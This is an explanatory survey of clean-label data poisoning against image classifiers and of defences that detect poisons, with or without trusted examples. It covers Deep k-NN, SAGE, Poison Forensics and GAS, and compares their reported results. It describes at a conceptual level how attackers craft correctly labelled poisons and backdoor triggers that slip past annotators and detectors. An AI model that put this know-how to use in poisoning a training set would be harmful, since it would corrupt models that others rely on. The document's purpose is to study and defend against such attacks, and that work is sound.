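# Detecting clean-label data poisoning with few trusted examples

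## What is a clean-label poison, and why does its label not give it away?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker alters some of the examples in a dataset, and when someone else trains a model on it, the model makes an error the attacker chose in advance. In the crudest form, the attacker labels a photograph of an airplane "frog", and anyone who compares the picture with its label can see the mistake. A clean-label poison is correctly labeled, so this comparison doesn't reveal it. An example is a picture of a frog, labeled "frog", whose pixels the attacker has changed slightly.

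Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) named this kind of attack in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. They pointed out that an attacker needs no influence over the people who label the data, because the attacker can put the pictures on the web and wait for a scraper to collect them and an honest annotator to label them. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a finding by Carlini and others that an adversary could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a web-scale image collection, by buying expired domains that the collection still pointed to.

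In the threat model of Han and colleagues, which is typical, the defender sees only the finished dataset and does not know how many examples are poisoned, which error the attacker wants or which method the attacker used. Checking the trained model's overall accuracy does not reveal the attack, because the model behaves normally on almost all inputs. People who inspect the images one by one miss most of the poisons. Experts could instead examine a few dozen training examples closely, determine which are poisoned, and have a program compare the rest with those few. Whether that can work depends on what traces an attack leaves in the data.

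### Frogs among the airplanes

*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the attack with one airplane picture and a few frog pictures. The attacker wants a model to label the airplane picture, called the target, as a frog. The target is not in the training set, and the attacker never alters it. Frog is the base class, the class whose images the attacker alters and whose label the attacker wants the model to give the target.

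Most of an image classifier is a feature extractor, which turns a picture into a vector, or list of numbers. The small network that Shafahi and colleagues used for frogs and airplanes produced 193 numbers per picture, and a larger one, InceptionV3, produced 2,048. Each picture's numbers serve as the coordinates of a point in feature space. In a well-trained network, pictures of frogs mostly lie near each other, as do pictures of airplanes. The network's last layer separates the groups with a flat boundary.

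There are two common ways to say how near two points are. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance: subtract the two vectors, square the differences, add them up and take the root. Cosine similarity ignores length and compares direction only:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) are 5 units apart by Euclidean distance, but their cosine similarity is 1 because they point the same way. Peri and colleagues use Euclidean distance and Han and colleagues use cosine similarity, so "near" has a slightly different meaning in each detector.

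The attacker slightly changes the pixels of some frog pictures so that a person still sees frogs, but the feature extractor places them among the airplanes, close to the target airplane. An annotator labels them "frog", and they are used to train a model along with the rest of the data. Training moves the decision boundary so that the poisoned frogs fall on the frog side, matching their labels, and the target, which is right beside them, ends up on the frog side too. Training doesn't correct this error because the target is not in the training set.

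Shafahi and colleagues wrote the goal of this first attack, feature collision, as a quantity to make as small as possible:

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β ‖x − b‖²

Here x is the poison, t the target, b the original frog picture (the base image) and f the feature extractor. The first term is the squared distance between the poison and the target in feature space, and making it small puts the frog close to the airplane. The second is the squared pixel distance between the poison and the original frog, and making it small keeps the picture looking like a frog. The weight β sets how much the second term counts. Both terms can be small at once because the extractor is a complicated function, and pixel changes that a person would ignore can change its output a lot.

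The label doesn't reveal the poison because it accurately describes what a person sees in the image. In feature space, however, a poisoned image labelled "frog" has airplanes for neighbours. Peri and colleagues built their Deep k-NN defence on this mismatch.

### What the victim trains makes a difference

The moving-boundary explanation holds for transfer learning, a common shortcut in which the victim freezes a pretrained feature extractor and trains only the last layer on new data. Shafahi and colleagues ran the attack 1,099 times on a classifier of dogs and fish, each time with a single poison and a different target, and it succeeded every time. The boundary turned by 23 degrees on average, while accuracy on other test images fell by only 0.2 points from 99.5%. They caution that the last layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than there were training images (1,801), so it could fit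 any odd example.

When the victim trained all the layers in the airplane and frog experiment of Shafahi and colleagues, a single poison failed. The network adjusted its feature extractor until the poisoned frog was back among the frogs in feature space. The airplane stayed where it was, and the boundary hardly moved. The attack needed about 50 poisons, made from varied base images with a faint overlay of the target on each. Training on these moved the target into the base class. The attack then worked about 60% of the time when the target was a bird and the base class was dogs.

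The choice of feature extractor is part of the detection method. A network trained on the poisoned data may place a poison back among the other examples of its labeled class, whereas a network that never saw the poison would place it near the target.

Even those experiments began from a network with trained weights. An attacker who relies on positions in a known feature space faces a harder task still when the network is trained from scratch, with all weights starting at random values. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) summarises a benchmark in which the one attack designed for training from scratch succeeded 26% of the time on a small image dataset, and every other attack less than 3%. On a second dataset, the paper's own attack came first with 44%, so an attack designed for transfer learning can also work against training from scratch.

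### Later attacks and their traces

Attackers using feature collision often do not know which feature extractor the victim will use, and a frog image that matches the airplane in one feature space may not match it in another. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, also noticed that forcing an exact match tends to leave visible marks. In one example, the outline of a fish appeared in pictures of a hook. Their convex polytope attack instead surrounds the target with poisons at some distance in feature space. A linear classifier that puts all the poisons on the frog side of its boundary must also put everything they enclose there, including the target.

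Aghakhani and colleagues found that in practice the target ended up near the edge of that enclosure, where a small difference between extractors could leave it outside. Their bullseye polytope attack keeps the target near the middle by keeping the average of the poisons' vectors close to it. They report a success rate 26.75% higher than convex polytope's when the victim retrains all the layers of a pretrained network. Both attacks leave a group of base-class images spread around one point in another class's region, though a single poison may lie well away from the target.

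Gradient matching leaves a less obvious trace. A network is trained in small steps, and at each step the gradient gives the direction in which to change the weights to reduce the error. The simplest way to teach a network that the airplane is a frog would be to train it on the airplane with the label "frog", but a clean-label attacker can't mislabel images. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl et al., 2020) instead alters images of frogs so that their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction as the mislabelled airplane's would, as measured by cosine similarity. Training on these frogs then teaches the network the wrong label for the airplane, even though the airplane isn't in the training set. This works on networks trained from scratch, including a standard one trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where altering 0.1% of the images was enough. The method doesn't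 require the poisons to lie near the target in feature space, so a search for frogs among airplanes is less likely to find them.

All the attacks described so far are triggerless, meaning that they aim at one chosen target and change nothing at test time. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a pattern, the trigger, to some training images of the base class, and later adds it to any input they want the model to misclassify. (Backdoor papers usually call the base class the "target class".) This is difficult with correct labels because the network can classify frogs by their natural features without learning the trigger. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) reports that an arbitrary trigger on ordinary images worked only when it was added to an extreme share of the class, for example 70% on one benchmark.

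Zeng and colleagues solved this by designing a trigger that the network responds to as a strong sign of the class. Poisons making up 0.05% of the training set then caused 85.81% of triggered test images to be classified as the attacker's class. Every poison carries the same pattern. In the basic version, that pattern contains a lot of high-frequency detail (abrupt changes from one pixel to the next), which a simple filter can detect, but the filter missed a smoother version they also made. Because the trigger points toward the interior of the base class, there is no reason to expect these poisons among another class's images.

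*Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the trigger unchanged and carefully selects which images to poison. It adds the trigger to images in the base class that lie far from the rest of the class in the feature space of a pretrained network. These images are hard to learn from their natural features, so a network trained on them relies on the trigger instead. The poisons are therefore outliers in their own class that share a pattern. Many clean images are also outliers, so a detector that removes everything unusual will remove them too.

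### How slight is a slight change?

Papers on these attacks state a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). A digital image stores each colour value as a number from 0 to 255, and ε is the most the attacker may change any of these numbers. With ε = 8, no value changes by more than about 3% of the full range. Han and colleagues test triggerless attacks at 8, 16 and 22. A larger budget gives the attacker more freedom but makes the change easier to see. Some backdoor triggers are small patches that overwrite a corner of the picture, so a limit on each pixel describes them poorly.

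Some attacks published as clean-label change images too visibly to qualify. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) recreated several attacks under common conditions. They found that feature collision, which originally penalised pixel changes but set no hard limit on them, could make a cat unrecognisable. Convex polytope at its original budget of 25.5 produced an extremely noisy airplane. Every attack became less effective when limited to ε = 8. Randomly flipping and cropping the training images, which is ordinary practice, also reduced the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 51% and that of convex polytope from 88% to 19%. A detector's results therefore mean little without the attack's success rate when no defence is used.

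### The datasets

Nearly all the evidence on detection comes from small image benchmarks. The most common is CIFAR-10. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes it as 32-by-32-pixel colour images in 10 classes, such as frogs and airplanes, with 50,000 images for training (5,000 per class) and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 also has 50,000 training images, but in 100 classes, according to TIB's library catalogue entry *CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100* (2024). Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 training images in 200 classes.

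Han and colleagues attack CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and use CIFAR-100 only to train their feature extractor. Their triggerless attacks place 500 poisons in CIFAR-10, which is 1% of the training set and a tenth of the base class. They place 250 in Tiny ImageNet, which is only 0.25% of the data but half of the base class, since classes average 500 images.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose that 500 of 50,000 training images are poisons, and that a detector flags 850 images, of which 490 are poisons.

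| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisons | 490 | 10 | 500 |
| Clean images | 360 | 49,140 | 49,500 |
| Total | 850 | 49,150 | 50,000 |

Recall is the share of all poisons that the detector flags, here 490 of 500, or 98%. Precision is the share of flagged images that are poisons, here 490 of 850, or just under 58%. Flagging images at random would give a precision of only 1%. The other 360 flagged images are false positives, and discarding them loses the defender only 0.7% of the clean data. Accuracy is uninformative here because a detector that flags nothing classifies 99% of the images correctly.

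Han and colleagues use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of removed images that are clean, which is 42% in this example. The more usual definition, the share of all clean images that are removed, gives 0.7%.

None of these figures shows whether the attack still works. Testing that requires removing the flagged images, training a model on the rest and trying the attack, which gives the attack success rate. For a triggerless attack, this is the share of trials in which the model gives the target the attacker's label. Han and colleagues run 20 trials per setting, so a rate of 5% means one success. Even no successes in 20 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about one in seven. For a backdoor attack, the success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model gives the attacker's label. On CIFAR-10 it is calculated from 9,000 images, so it is much more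 precise.

A defender can get a low attack success rate by discarding enough data. If all the poisons are frogs, deleting every frog brings the rate to zero with perfect recall, but it also removes 4,500 clean images and leaves a model that cannot recognise a frog. Han and colleagues found a less extreme case when they tested defences against gradient matching at ε = 16. Their own detector, SAGE, and EPIC, an earlier defence that drops examples whose gradients are isolated from the rest, both held the attack to 5%. SAGE removed 897 images on average, while EPIC removed 20,174, about 40% of the training set. EPIC caught only about 60 of the 500 poisons, whereas removing the same number of images at random would have caught about 200.

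## Where do trusted examples come from, and what do they cost?

A detector with a trusted set can compare the rest of the data with it, while a detector without one has to rely on what looks unusual. The set may contain verified clean examples, verified poisons or both. You can learn more about an attack from poisons than from clean examples, but poisons are much harder to get.

### What each kind shows

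Verified clean examples show how normal data are distributed. Given a few clean images of frogs and airplanes, a detector can measure how far any other image lies from them in feature space. But the distance doesn't show why an image is unusual, since a clean frog photographed from an odd angle may lie as far from the trusted frogs as one that an attacker altered. Han and colleagues point out that a defence with only clean examples must treat every departure from normal data as suspect.

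A verified poison shows where one particular attack lies in feature space. If an expert confirms that a frog image close to a certain airplane image is poisoned, other frog images near it deserve suspicion, but an odd-looking one elsewhere does not. SAGE compares each training image with verified examples of both poisoned and clean images. A verified poison may be useless against a second attack on the same data, whereas a verified clean image helps somewhat against any attack.

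Clean examples are plentiful. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a random draw of 20 unchecked images contains no poison 82% of the time. A program can improve on those odds, which are too low for a detector that a single poison in the trusted set can ruin. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), several of whom also developed the Narcissus attack, look for a split of the dataset such that a model trained on one part does badly on the other. Poisons tend to end up in the part left out of training, because altered images don't follow the pattern of the clean ones. On CIFAR-10, their program selected 1,000 images with no poisons among them, under twelve attack settings and with up to 40% of a class poisoned. It failed when half of a class was poisoned. The program supplies only clean examples, so a defender who also wants verified poisons needs another source.

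### Can people recognise a clean-label poison?

The obvious way to find poisons is to have people look for them. Zeng and colleagues tested this with 48 annotators from three data-labelling companies. They built 16 datasets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images each and poisoned 10% of each dataset, using a different attack for each. Three annotators inspected each dataset, and no annotator saw more than one. For each image, the annotators had to decide whether it was clean and matched its label.

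They did well whenever the attacker had changed the label, but barely better than chance when only the image had changed. They also flagged 9.13% of the clean images as poisoned. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the miss rates, assuming that 9.13% holds for each type of attack.

| What the attacker changed | Attacks | Poisons missed | Share of flagged images that are poisons | Share of passed images that are poisons |
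|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 8.3% | 53% | 1.0% |
| Label and image | 10 | 10.8% | 52% | 1.3% |
| Image only | 5 | over 86% | under 15% | about 9.5% |

On image-only attacks, the annotators flagged about 14% of the poisons and 9% of the clean images, so a flag was weak evidence that the image was poisoned. Someone who flagged a tenth of the images at random would miss 90% of the poisons, and a tenth of the flagged images would be poisons.

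Han and colleagues report that this study used 48 professional annotators and 16 attacks, and that annotators missed over 86% of image-only poisons. These numbers match the original, but the 86% comes from only five of the attacks and 15 of the annotators. All five attacks are clean-label backdoors, three of them versions of Narcissus, and none is triggerless. Han and colleagues write that inspection is unreliable "for precisely the attacks we study", but the inspection study included only one of the seven attacks in their experiments, Narcissus.

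People seem unlikely to do much better on triggerless poisons with a small perturbation budget. The basic version of Narcissus in the study could change each colour value by up to 16, while triggerless attacks often use a budget of 8. At a budget of 22, the changes might be easier to see. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether people would do better on images larger than CIFAR-10's.

### The price of two poisons

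Suppose that a defender wants two verified poisons and inspects training images at random until they turn up. The expected number of inspections is

n = k / (p × c)

where k is the number of poisons wanted, p is the poisoning rate and c is the share of poisons that the inspector recognises. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a perfect inspector needs 2 / 0.01 = 200 inspections on average. An inspector who catches 14% of poisons needs 2 / (0.01 × 0.14), or about 1,430. These are averages, and luck matters a lot with so few poisons. Even the perfect inspector would have to budget for about 470 images to have a 95% chance of finding two.

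The cost rises quickly when the attacker needs fewer poisons:

| Poisoning rate | Perfect inspector | Inspector who catches 14% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (triggerless attacks on CIFAR-10 in Han and colleagues' tests) | 200 | 1,430 |
| 0.25% (the same on Tiny ImageNet) | 800 | 5,710 |
| 0.05% (enough for Narcissus) | 4,000 | 28,570 |

The right-hand column is too optimistic because it ignores false positives. Over 1,430 inspections, someone with the annotators' error rates would flag two poisons and about 130 clean images, and couldn't tell them apart. More inspection of the same kind doesn't solve this. A defender who added all the flagged images to the trusted set as "verified poisons" would be wrong about nearly all of them.

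SAGE therefore depends on an expert who is far better than the annotators in the study. Han and colleagues accept this, writing that verification can't rely on quick visual screening and needs careful scrutiny of each example. But they don't describe what the expert would do, and it isn't obvious what the expert should look for in an image of a frog whose pixels have shifted by 3%. The poison is suspicious only in relation to other things, such as its neighbours in feature space or the mistake it causes.

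Somebody who notices the model calling an airplane a frog can infer that frog is probably the base class. In the CIFAR-10 example, a tenth of the frog images are poisoned, so a perfect inspector who looked only at those images would need 20 inspections instead of 200. Tracing methods go further and identify which frog images caused the mistake.

### Tracing by forgetting

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) starts with the misclassified input and the wrong label the model gave it. A single poisoned example contributes very little to the error, so the method tests groups of training examples and discards the benign ones until only the poisoned ones are left.

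1. For each training example, the program calculates how the weights in the model's last layer would move if the model were to forget the example. "Forgetting" here means giving every class the same probability. Each example thus becomes a vector that describes its effect on the model.
2. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, splits these vectors into two groups.
3. The program makes the model forget one group. It trains the model a little further so that it gives equal probabilities for images in the group, while still giving the right labels for all the other training data.
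4. It then checks the misclassified airplane. If the model is at least as confident as before that the airplane is a frog, the group wasn't needed for the error, and the program discards it as innocent.
5. The program splits what remains and repeats the process until it can't divide or discard anything more. Whatever is left counts as poison.

The test in step 4 uses the model's loss on the airplane with the label "frog", which is small when the model gives that label a high probability. For bullseye polytope on CIFAR-10, this loss averaged 0.61. Forgetting an innocent group lowered it to 0.39, and forgetting a poisoned group raised it to 8.81, so there was little risk of confusing the two. Clean-label poisons lay closer to the clean data than mislabelled ones, and the program needed about 11 rounds to isolate them, compared with about 3 for a simple backdoor with changed labels.

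On CIFAR-10, recall was 96.8% for both bullseye polytope and gradient matching, with precision of 98.4% and 99.7% respectively. Results on ImageNet were about as good, and few other methods in the field have evidence from a large dataset. With a single graphics card, a trace took about 20 minutes on CIFAR-10 and a little over three hours on ImageNet. When Shan and colleagues used Deep k-NN for the same task, its precision on the two CIFAR-10 attacks was only 36% and 49%.

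The poisons that the method missed seem to have been mostly ineffective. Shan and colleagues suspected that the attack had failed to move some images to their intended positions, and that these images contributed little to the error. When they raised the perturbation budget, which makes each poison more effective, recall rose from 94.9% to 99.4%.

In one test, they also let the attacker try to hide from the trace by making the poisons' vectors resemble those of clean images. This cut the success rate of bullseye polytope from 86% to 20%, and the trace still found 95% of the poisons in the attacks that worked.

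To use the method, however, the investigator must have the trained model, the whole training set, the training procedure and the exact input the model got wrong.

### Tracing by gradients

*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) instead scores every training example by its influence on the error. It builds on TracInCP, an existing method that saves copies of the model at several points during training. At each of these checkpoints, TracInCP compares the gradient for the training example with the gradient for the misclassified input under its wrong label. If the gradients point the same way, a training step on the frog also pushes the model toward labeling the airplane a frog. TracInCP compares the gradients by their dot product, which depends on their lengths as well as their directions.

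Differences in gradient length can hide poisons. An example's gradient is short when the model already fits it well, and networks often learn poisons quickly and confidently. Suppose a poison's gradient points in nearly the same direction as the airplane's, with a cosine similarity of 0.9, but has a length of only 0.001, while a clean image's gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.05 and a length of 1. If the airplane's gradient also has length 1, the poison scores 0.0009 and the clean image 0.05, so the clean image appears over fifty times as influential.

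Hammoudeh and Lowd showed the effect in a deliberately easy case, training networks on 10,000 images of frogs and airplanes together with 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". The networks then classified every new zero as an airplane, clearly because of those 150 examples. Yet none of the existing methods they tried consistently ranked the zeros among the five most influential training examples.

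Their remedy, which they call renormalisation, is to divide each gradient by its length, leaving only the direction. The resulting method is GAS, for gradient aggregated similarity:

GAS(z, t) = Σ (η / b) × cos(g_z, g_t)

The sum runs over the checkpoints. z is a training example, t is the misclassified input, and g_z and g_t are their gradients at each checkpoint. The learning rate η is the size of the training step, and b is the number of examples in each step. With this change, the zeros ranked highest. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that in tests on images, speech and text, GAS often finds every poison without flagging any clean example.

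GAS measures much the same alignment that gradient matching is designed to create, but the attack only has to align the poisons' combined gradient, while GAS scores each poison separately.

GAS needs no verified clean data, but it does need the full training set and the checkpoints saved during training, so the defender must have kept both. It also gives some help with noticing the attack, which Poison Forensics mostly doesn't address. A model that is 95% accurate misclassifies 500 of 10,000 test images even without an attacker, so one more mistake, on the attacker's target, is hard to notice. Hammoudeh and Lowd calculate GAS scores for each input the defender is worried about, and look for inputs on which an unusual number of training examples have a very strong influence. Ordinary inputs tend to have many weak influences and few strong ones. The defender still has to include the target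 among the inputs to check.

### Newer tracing work

Later papers have found weaknesses in both methods. In *UTrace*, Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) object that forgetting data, as Poison Forensics does, differs from truly removing it, and that an attacker can exploit the difference. Even perfect forgetting can fail at their goal, which is to trace an attack to the people who supplied the data. If two suppliers contribute the same poisons, removing either one's data leaves the other's copies in place, so the error persists and both suppliers appear innocent. Their own method adds up gradient similarities, like those GAS uses, over each supplier's most relevant examples.

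*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024; NeurIPS 2025) also traces attacks to participants, here in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without handing over their data. Jia, Fang and colleagues found that Poison Forensics and GAS do worse on ordinary centralised training when the data are unbalanced. Results on CIFAR-10 don't reveal this problem because its classes are all the same size.

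In *PIFC-CLD* (February 2026), Abomakhleb, Abd Jalil and colleagues propose a simpler but much less convincing method. They take all the training images of the class that the model wrongly predicted, split them into two clusters and use the distance to the misclassified image to decide which cluster is poisoned. They claim 99% precision and 95% recall against bullseye polytope on CIFAR-10. But they tested only that attack, and they treat the nearer cluster as the poisoned one in one passage and the farther cluster in another.

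### Which sources have anyone tested?

Han and colleagues name data forensics, incident response, and expert or crowdsourced inspection as realistic sources of verified examples, but they test none of them. They poisoned the datasets themselves, so they knew the true status of every image without having to inspect it. When 15 professionals were tested on clean-label backdoors, ordinary inspection failed. It is therefore an assumption that a careful expert would succeed.

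Tracing has the best evidence of any source, although Shan and colleagues always gave the investigators a real target to start from in their experiments. A defender who needs only two poisons could also tolerate a less accurate trace. At the 98.4% precision that Poison Forensics reached on bullseye polytope, two examples picked at random from its output would both be poisons about 97% of the time. But tracing begins after the attack has worked, and if it finds 97% of the poisons, the defender can delete them, leaving little for a detector to find in that dataset. The verified poisons would be more useful for screening new data from the same supplier, which none of these papers tests.

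## How much can nearest neighbours find with no trusted examples?

A defender who hasn't verified any examples still has the labels, which in a clean-label attack are all correct. Deep k-NN, which Peri and colleagues first posted in 2019, uses the labels to find images that lie among images of another class in feature space. It caught nearly every poison in their experiments. When Han and colleagues tested it again in October 2026, it missed most of the poisons.

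### How the vote works

Deep k-NN needs a feature extractor and one number, k.

1. Run every training image through the feature extractor.
2. For each image, find the k other images whose vectors are nearest by Euclidean distance.
3. Count the labels of those k neighbours. If the image's own label isn't the most common one, drop the image.
4. Train the model on the images that remain.

Suppose 10 poisoned frogs surround the target airplane, deep inside the airplane class. With k = 15, a poison's neighbours could be the 9 other poisons and 6 airplanes. Most neighbours are then labelled "frog", so the poison stays in the data. With k = 21, at most 9 neighbours are poisons and at least 12 are airplanes, so the poison is removed. The poisons can't form a majority when k is more than twice their number. They could still be the largest group if the other neighbours came from several classes, but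 Peri and colleagues found that a neighbourhood usually contained only two classes.

The defender doesn't know how many poisons there are, but can choose a k large enough for any plausible number. Peri and colleagues recommend a k between one and two times the size of the largest class, which on CIFAR-10 means 5,000 to 10,000. If k is too small, the nearest neighbours of a poison in a tight cluster can all be other poisons. If k is too large, an ordinary airplane's neighbours include all the other airplanes plus images from other classes, and the vote starts to remove clean images. In their tests, the trained model's accuracy fell slightly once k passed twice the class size and sharply beyond four times.

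The rule about k also assumes that a poison's clean neighbours are airplanes. If the attacker has moved a frog only part of the way towards the airplanes, and 3,000 of its 5,000 nearest neighbours are clean frogs, "frog" wins the vote no matter how few poisons there are.

### The original experiments

Peri and colleagues made 16 sets of 50 feature-collision poisons and tested each set separately on CIFAR-10 with k = 5,000. They took the features from a small network they had trained only on clean data.

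The convex polytope experiment was much smaller. The victim took a network pretrained on 48,000 images and fine-tuned it on about 500 more, including 5 poisons. Peri and colleagues made 102 sets of poisons and used k = 50, the number of images per class. They ran the test on eight network architectures, including two that the attacker had not used to make the poisons.

Three simpler filters served as baselines for Deep k-NN. One removes the images furthest from the centre of their class. Another, a one-class support vector machine, draws a boundary around each class and removes the images outside it. The third removes images at random.

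| Defence | Feature collision: poisons removed | Clean images lost | Convex polytope: poisons removed | Clean images lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 510 of 510 | 4.3% |
| Distance from class centre | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 509 of 510 | 9.1% |
| One-class support vector machine | 168 of 800 | 1.0% | 114 of 510 | 7.1% |
| Random removal | 84 of 800 | 10.0% | 47 of 510 | 10.0% |

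None of the attacks worked after Deep k-NN had filtered the data. The filter removed about 300 clean images along with 50 poisons, so its precision was only 14%. Those clean images make up 0.6% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, which is a reasonable loss.

Two features of the experiment favoured the defence. Peri and colleagues tested only sets of poisons that had fooled an undefended model, which mostly excluded sets that had failed to reach the target's neighbourhood. They also gave Deep k-NN a feature extractor trained on tens of thousands of images known to be clean. The method needs no verified examples for its vote, but a defender whose whole dataset is suspect would still have to obtain such a feature extractor.

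Peri and colleagues acknowledged that Deep k-NN relies on how these two attacks group poisons in feature space, and that it might do worse against an attack that doesn't group them this way. They presented the defence as a baseline for testing stronger attacks.

### The 2026 re-test

Han and colleagues set k to the class size. The table shows how many of the 500 poisons in CIFAR-10 Deep k-NN found on average at each pixel budget.

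| Attack | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 34 (7%) | 85 (17%) | 115 (23%) |
| Bullseye polytope | 65 (13%) | 176 (35%) | 219 (44%) |
| Gradient matching | 19 (4%) | 39 (8%) | 56 (11%) |

This is still much better than chance. In the worst case, Deep k-NN removed 205 images, of which 19 were poisons, while a random choice of 205 would have included two. It removed almost the same number of clean images every time, between 186 and 188 on average. These were presumably the same odd-looking images in each dataset, and the attack affected only how many poisons were removed with them.

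Attack success fell much more than expected from these recall figures. At ε = 8, Deep k-NN removed only 13% of the bullseye polytope poisons, yet the attack worked in 4 of 20 trials instead of all 20. This may be because the poisons furthest inside the target's class contribute most to the attack and are also the easiest to detect.

The results for gradient matching are harder to accept. At ε = 8, removing 19 of 500 poisons apparently cut attack success from 75% to 10%. Test accuracy also fell from 94.9% to 89.7%, but losing 205 of 50,000 images shouldn't lower accuracy by five points. The defended and undefended models probably differed in some other way, such as how they were trained, which may also have weakened the attack.

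On Tiny ImageNet, Deep k-NN found 78 of 250 bullseye polytope poisons. Its vote was less secure here because k was only about 500, roughly twice the number of poisons.

### Why did it find so few?

The most likely explanation is that the poisons were mostly still among the frogs. With small pixel changes, an attacker may move a frog toward the airplanes but not far enough for airplanes to outnumber frogs among its 5,000 nearest neighbours. The vote then matches the poison's label. This is an inference, because Han and colleagues don't report the classes of the poisons' neighbours.

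The number of poisons can't be the reason on CIFAR-10, where k was ten times as large. Excluding failed attacks from the original experiments isn't enough to explain it either, since bullseye polytope succeeded in at least 95% of undefended trials in the re-test.

The results are consistent with the difference in pixel budgets. Feature collision and convex polytope originally allowed larger pixel changes than any budget in the re-test. Recall rose with the budget for all three attacks, as expected if larger changes move more poisons out of their own class. Recall was lowest for gradient matching, which doesn't try to place poisons near the target. Geiping and colleagues found that gradient-matching poisons at ε = 16 were distributed like clean images in a victim model's feature space, and concluded that filtering would be little better than guessing.

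Bullseye polytope at ε = 8 fits less well. The attacker knew the victim's feature extractor and tried to centre the poisons on the target, and the attack worked every time. Many of the poisons should have moved away from the frogs, at least in that feature space, yet Deep k-NN found only 13% of them. Perhaps the attack moved the poisons only part of the way to the target, but 500 of them were enough for it to succeed anyway. Or perhaps Deep k-NN used the features of a different network, where the poisons were still close to ordinary frogs. Han and colleagues don't specify which network they used for Deep k-NN. Counting the frogs among each poison's neighbours in both feature spaces would settle the question.

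Another re-test suggests that Deep k-NN may also fail when there are enough poisons to win the neighbours' vote. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) tested it in transfer learning, with poisons making up 14% of the data and pixel budgets from 10 to 30. Averaged over four architectures, feature collision still worked 8% of the time after filtering, gradient matching 48% and bullseye polytope 66%. A CIFAR-10 class is 10% of the data, so the recommended k covers 10% to 20% of the data, but it would have to cover more than 28% for clean examples to outvote the poisons. Both re-tests come from researchers proposing a rival detector, so neither group had much reason to make Deep k-NN perform as well as it could.

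### Choosing the feature space

The alternative detector in *Have You Poisoned My Data?* also works without trusted examples, but it uses many layers of the network. For each image, it records the mean and variance of the network's internal values at every batch-normalisation layer (a standard component that rescales those values). It calculates the same statistics for each class and removes any image that is closer to another class than to its own. Removing these images reduced average attack success to 3–4% for all three attacks, with almost no loss of accuracy.

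By this measure, even gradient-matching poisons overlapped with the target's class. This seems to contradict Geiping and colleagues, but they measured distances in the feature space of a model trained on the poisons, whereas the 2024 paper used a fixed, pretrained network that the attacker knew and had optimised the poisons against. The overlap may be visible only in such a network, or only in its earlier layers. The results don't show whether the detector would work when the attacker and defender use different networks.

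Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, ran the same nearest-neighbour test in several feature spaces. They report AUROC, the probability that the test ranks a random poison as more suspicious than a random clean image, where 0.5 is chance. The test scored 0.546 with features from the model trained on the poisoned data. It scored 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public network trained without labels. It scored 0.995 with features from a network that had the same architecture as the poisoned model but was trained on correct labels.

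The attack in that study changes 3% of the labels and leaves every image alone, which is the reverse of a clean-label attack. The advice to search features that the poison hasn't influenced probably applies to both. But a better feature extractor may not help against clean-label poisons. If it represents an altered frog image much as a person would, the image ends up among the other frogs, and its neighbours have the same label. Deep k-NN can catch the poison only if the attacker's changes fool both its own feature extractor and the victim's.

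### Neighbours in beta poisoning

In *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (Gulciftci and Gursoy, 2025), a neighbour-based defence achieved perfect scores, but against beta poisoning, a very different attack that aims to lower a model's overall accuracy. The attacker blends images of one class, such as ships, and labels the result as another, such as airplanes. The label doesn't match the content, so these aren't clean-label poisons.

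The blends lie very close together, so one defence flags any image whose average distance to its neighbours is unusually small. On a two-class CIFAR-10 task where a fifth of the data was poisoned, it found every poison and flagged no clean images. But Gulciftci and Gursoy chose the distance threshold that gave the best accuracy, which a real defender couldn't do without knowing which images were poisoned.

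Their other neighbour-based defence compares the majority label among an image's nearest neighbours with the majority label in a neighbourhood twice as large. If the two differ, the image may belong to a small group of poisons inside another class. This defence found 98% of the poisons on CIFAR-10, but only 62% of the images it flagged were poisons. The idea could apply to feature collision, but Gulciftci and Gursoy leave tests on other attacks to future work. Neither defence would help with a poison that is still surrounded by clean images of its own class.

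### Searching for groups within a class

Several other detectors need no trusted set and look for a group of images that differs from the rest. Researchers developed most of them for backdoor attacks, in which all the poisons carry the same trigger.

Activation clustering takes the final-layer features of each class, splits them into two clusters and treats the smaller one as poisoned. It relies on the poisons forming a separate cluster. In an ordinary backdoor attack, the images labelled "frog" include real frogs and, say, trucks with a trigger, so the split is easy to find. Clean-label poisons are also images of frogs, so the two clusters may instead separate frogs on grass from frogs on a white background. Peri and colleagues note that convex polytope poisons, which surround the target, don't always form a recognisable cluster.

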